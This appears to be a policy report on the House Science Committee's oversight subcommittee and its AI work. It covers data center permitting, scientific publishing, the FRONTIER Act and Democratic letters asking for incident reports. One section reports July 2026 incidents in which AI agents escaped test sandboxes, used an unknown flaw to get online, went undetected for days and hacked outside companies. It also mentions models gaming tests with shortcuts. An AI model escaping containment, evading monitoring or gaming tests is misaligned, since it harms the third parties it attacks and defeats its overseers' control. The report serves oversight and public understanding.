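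House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026) mentions no reply to the October letters. It announces new letters, sent on November 12, that told more than 30 agencies, companies and individuals to preserve their records. Recipients included the mining company USA Rare Earth and the climate scientists John Christy and Judith Curry. Lofgren reminded agency heads that the Federal Records Act already required them to keep official records, including messages on personal devices. She warned private recipients that the committee might treat a failure to preserve material as obstruction.

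By then Democrats had won the House, so the recipients had reason to take these letters more seriously than the earlier ones. If Lofgren became chair, she could follow them with subpoenas.

### After the 2026 elections

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. The next day, Lofgren said she would seek the chair of the Science Committee and continue the investigations Democrats had begun in the minority, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026).

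FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) described her as poised to lead the committee, which she has never chaired. She told FedScoop she wanted to examine canceled Energy Department grants, money that NSF appeared to be withholding, the EPA's replacement of its research office, and the role of political appointees in awarding grants. She also wanted laws that give agencies less freedom over how they spend research money. Her priorities for legislation included AI, quantum technology and fusion, but she thought politics might make an AI bill harder to pass.

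A Democrat will replace McCormick as subcommittee chair when the new Congress begins in January 2027, because the majority party holds the post. A Republican will become ranking member. Sykes won another term (Abbott, 2026, *Rep. Emilia Sykes wins reelection to 13th District serving Akron, surrounding areas*), but she does not automatically become chair, because the committee's Democrats will vote on the post.

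## AI in the subcommittee's work since 2025

Only one of the hearings McCormick is known to have chaired was mainly about AI. That hearing, on February 24, 2026, was about electricity and how to get more data centers built. AI developers need these warehouses full of computers to train their models and run them for users. The largest can draw as much power as a city.

Three people testified, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Powering America's AI Future*. Paige Lambermont was a research fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and light regulation. Marsden Hanna led energy and sustainability policy at Google. Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied the long-term effects of data centers.

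### Why permits matter

No single federal permit covers a data center. The developer usually needs local zoning approval and an air-quality permit for backup diesel generators. It also needs a power connection. The utility or regional grid operator studies whether existing lines and power plants can carry the extra load, then works out which upgrades are necessary and who pays for them.

Federal environmental review often matters more for the energy projects that supply a data center than for the building itself. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study a project's environmental effects before approving or funding it. A data center on private land, built without federal money, may never need such a study, but a transmission line across federal land generally does. The act doesn't forbid harmful projects, but opponents can sue over an inadequate study, so agencies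 have a reason to write long ones. Developers can often build a data center in two or three years, while a long transmission line can take ten.

A 2023 law sought to speed up federal environmental reviews by giving agencies one year to finish shorter reviews and two years to finish full ones, with extensions allowed. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to approve large data centers and their power equipment faster.

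### The case for building faster

Republicans at the hearing, like Lambermont and Hanna, wanted more energy supply to help lower costs, and they argued that simpler permitting would bring it sooner, according to Roll Call's *Trump touts push to contain AI energy costs*. The argument is strongest if AI's demand for electricity will grow whatever Congress does. In that case, delaying a power plant leaves more buyers competing for the same electricity, and households pay more.

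McCormick said he did not want to eliminate all environmental review or change the rules dramatically, but added that "we do need to change" (Davidson, 2026, *Lawmakers split on speeding up data center permitting*).

He also raised the problem of who pays for the infrastructure data centers need, which faster permits would not solve. He told the hearing that data centers can use 10 to 50 times as much electricity per square foot as traditional buildings, and that utilities have traditionally spread the cost of infrastructure across all their customers. If a utility spent $200 million on lines and a substation for one data center and divided the bill equally among a million customers, each would pay $200 for equipment that most of them would never use. McCormick praised companies that fund new generating capacity themselves.

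In response, Hanna told members, "At Google we pay our way," Roll Call reported. He said the company pays for all the electricity its data centers use and writes its contracts so that it also pays for the extra grid equipment they need.

That arrangement would protect other customers from the $200 charge, but not fully from higher power prices. In much of the country, generators sell electricity into a regional market, where a large new buyer can push up the price for everyone until more supply is added. Hanna was also describing one company's contracts. A smaller developer might not have the money to make the same promise, or might go out of business before the utility recovered its costs.

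Obernolte, who took part although he no longer had a seat on the subcommittee, described two competing accounts of how data centers affect electricity prices. Their demand for power could raise prices, or the new plants built for them could produce a surplus that lowers prices. Either could be true, depending largely on whether the plants open before the demand arrives. Faster permits would help plants open sooner, though they can't shorten the wait for turbines and transformers.

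That evening, in the State of the Union address, Trump announced a "ratepayer protection pledge" under which major technology companies would provide for their own power needs. He had written in January that they should "pay their own way," a position McCormick shared.

### Local costs and missing data

Several townships in Sykes's district already had data centers, and she wanted the jobs and tax revenue. But she objected to residents paying higher electricity bills to raise Silicon Valley's profits. Sykes (2026) said in *Ranking Member Sykes Opening Statement at Hearing on Data Center Permitting* that Ohio had 217 data centers, the fifth most of any state. Seven were in Summit County, which includes Akron, and four were in neighboring Stark County.

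Her main example was a site in Akron owned by Solai, a cryptocurrency company. She said it could draw enough electricity for 63,000 homes, in a city with nearly 85,000. She put its use at about 83 megawatts "per day". A megawatt is already a rate of use, but 83 megawatts is roughly what 63,000 American homes draw on average. Sykes also cited the company's $10 million fine over foreign bribery and studies linking such sites to air pollution.

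The example shows how much power one site can demand from a local grid. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a cryptocurrency operation can shut down more easily when power is scarce than a data center with users waiting for answers. Sykes wanted "strong guardrails" and more research before the country committed to an unprecedented expansion. She contrasted this with the Trump administration's approach, which she described as rapid growth with few safeguards.

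Lofgren worried about strain on the grid, heavy use of water for cooling, fumes from diesel generators, noise, and a setback for clean energy if the new power came from fossil fuels. But she expected communities to differ on whether to accept a data center. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on Data Center Permitting*, Lofgren (2026) argued that they all needed basic information about a data center's electricity and water use, its effects on air quality and noise, and what it might do to energy prices. Researchers needed this information too, because they had to rely heavily on estimates and assumptions.

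Masanet co-wrote a 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report which estimated that data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and forecast a share of 6.7 to 12 percent for 2028. A utility planning for the top of that range would build far more than one planning for the bottom, and its customers could have to pay for capacity that isn't needed.

Lofgren also appealed to the industry's self-interest, warning that building quickly without regard for local effects would cause a backlash. She said the backlash was already beginning.

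Her request for data is compatible with McCormick's request for speed. Congress could, for example, offer faster reviews to developers who publish their expected electricity and water use. The subcommittee could also write to companies to ask for the figures.

The Science Committee could do little about permits directly because the Natural Resources Committee handles the main environmental review law and the Energy and Commerce Committee handles most electricity policy. The House had already passed a broad permitting bill from Natural Resources, the SPEED Act, in December 2025, two months before the hearing. The Science Committee's most natural contribution would be a bill on research or measurement, such as one directing the Energy Department's laboratories to collect better data.

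### AI and scientific publishing

AI came up again on April 15, 2026, at the subcommittee's hearing on scientific publishing. McCormick said that research needed enforceable standards of credibility to guard against AI hallucinations, falsified findings and other misconduct, according to COSSA's *House SST Investigation and Oversight Subcommittee Holds Hearing*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist.

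Members were also concerned about paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless research papers and sell authorship to scientists who need publications for a job or promotion. Mills were operating before today's chatbots existed. Many of the more than 8,000 papers that the publisher Hindawi retracted in 2023 had appeared before ChatGPT's release. But AI makes the business cheaper, and it lets a mill generate a new text for each customer instead of copying an old one, which makes plagiarism software less useful.

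An honest scientist may also use AI to draft a paper and miss a reference it invented. Journals can catch invented references by checking them, but they may need the original data to detect a fabricated experiment. A ban on AI-written text would therefore prohibit some harmless editing without stopping carefully faked results.

The three witnesses were Carl Maxwell, representing the Association of American Publishers; Kate Travis, managing editor of Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers; and Jason Owen-Smith, director of the Institute for Research on Innovation and Science at the University of Michigan.

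Sykes concentrated on the Trump administration, criticizing its cuts to research and its executive order on "gold standard" science, which tells agencies to use research that is transparent and reproducible. Opponents fear that political appointees will use those standards to dismiss findings they dislike. Sykes also objected to a proposal in the president's 2027 budget to restrict the use of federal money for publishing and subscription fees, warning that it would "pull the rug out from under the research field."

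The fees affect the AI problem in two ways. Publishers need income to pay for checks on fraud, but a journal that charges authors for each accepted paper earns more by accepting more papers. A limit on fees could weaken the checks at careful journals, but it could also reduce the income of journals that accept papers carelessly.

### The Research and Technology Subcommittee

The Research and Technology Subcommittee, under Obernolte, held most of the Science Committee's AI hearings. In April 2025 it examined DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose low-cost models nearly matched the best American ones. On January 14, 2026, it held a hearing on the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 program for cutting regulation, building data centers and promoting American AI abroad. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, was the only witness, according to the House Science Committee's *Research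 and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026).

McCormick's subcommittee could just as easily have held the January hearing, because questioning a senior official about how the government is carrying out its own plan is ordinary oversight.

On December 1, 2026, Obernolte held a hearing on how AI was improving American lives and advancing discovery. The House Science Committee listed four witnesses, including Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, and Gevorg Grigoryan, a co-founder of the drug company Generate:Biomedicines. The others led Rhodium Scientific and A11yVets. None came from NIST or a company building frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

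GAO also received a request in February 2026 to review AI rules. Such a review can give members a detailed account of existing requirements before they decide what to add or remove.

In July 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, his most ambitious AI proposal. The bill would require all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, according to Hashim's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Larger developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," CFO Dive reported.

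### The July 2026 incidents

The bill came out as AI companies were disclosing the kind of incident it was meant to cover. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each revealed that AI agents had broken out of their environments during cybersecurity tests and hacked other companies, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). AI agents are systems that can take a series of actions on their own, such as running programs or using websites.

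According to a letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson published by the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, OpenAI had meant to test its model without internet access. The letter says the model used a previously unknown security flaw to get online, reportedly went undetected for days, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed three separate incidents.

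On August 10, 29 lawmakers led by Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, asked OpenAI how it monitored agents during tests and whether the models had evaded its safety controls. A letter to Anthropic criticized the company for not releasing the relevant logs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). The letter to Johnson called for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. The Next Web reviewed the responses from Congress and state officials at the time and found several letters but no hearing, subpoena or rule.

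### The 48-hour letter

House Democratic committee leaders made a broader request on October 28, 2026, six days before the midterm elections. They wrote to five leading frontier AI companies, asking them to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

Lofgren, the Science Committee's ranking member, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the ranking member of Energy and Commerce, announced the letter, according to Targeted News Service. They were already ex officio co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, according to Lofgren's office. Foushee, the subcommittee's former ranking member, was one of the commission's three regular co-chairs.

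Lofgren's office justified the request by arguing that Congress had to close gaps in AI law but needed "the best information available" to do it well, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The July incidents support that argument. If companies decide when to disclose an incident, lawmakers may hear about it only after the company has chosen what to tell them.

It is difficult to decide when a 48-hour reporting deadline should start. The letter from Casar's group described Anthropic's models as hacking companies without Anthropic's knowledge, so a deadline counted from the attack could have passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives companies a reason not to look very hard. A reporting system would therefore need rules on monitoring as well as deadlines.

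It would also need a clear threshold for what to report. Models often do small things their developers did not intend, such as finding a shortcut that passes a test without solving the problem. Reporting every case would give congressional staff more reports than they could handle, but reporting only cases with an outside victim would leave out an escape that a company stopped just in time, which might be the most useful warning. A report written within two days could be wrong or reveal a security flaw before anyone had fixed it. A brief first notice, with a fuller account later, would reduce those risks.

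The letter had no legal force, and its senders, as members of the minority, could not issue a subpoena. Even a subpoena would only cover records of past incidents. A standing duty to report future incidents would require a law like the FRONTIER Act.

The letter was a Democratic initiative that did not involve the subcommittee's Republican majority. House Science Committee Democrats' *Investigations and Oversight (119th Congress)* lists it among the subcommittee's recent activity. The list also includes letters that Lofgren sent to the energy and commerce secretaries for the full committee, so this letter's inclusion doesn't show that Sykes signed it.

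### Frontier safety and NIST's testing center

None of the subcommittee's seven confirmed hearings since January 2025 was about the safety of frontier models or NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department gave the center that name in June 2025; it was previously the AI Safety Institute. The center works with companies to test advanced models, especially for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

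Because the center is part of NIST, it is one of the easiest AI subjects for the subcommittee to take up. McCormick could ask which models the center tests before release, whether it has enough staff, and when it learned of the July escapes.

On June 4, 2026, before the July disclosures, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on how frontier models and AI agents were changing cybersecurity. Its witnesses included Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).
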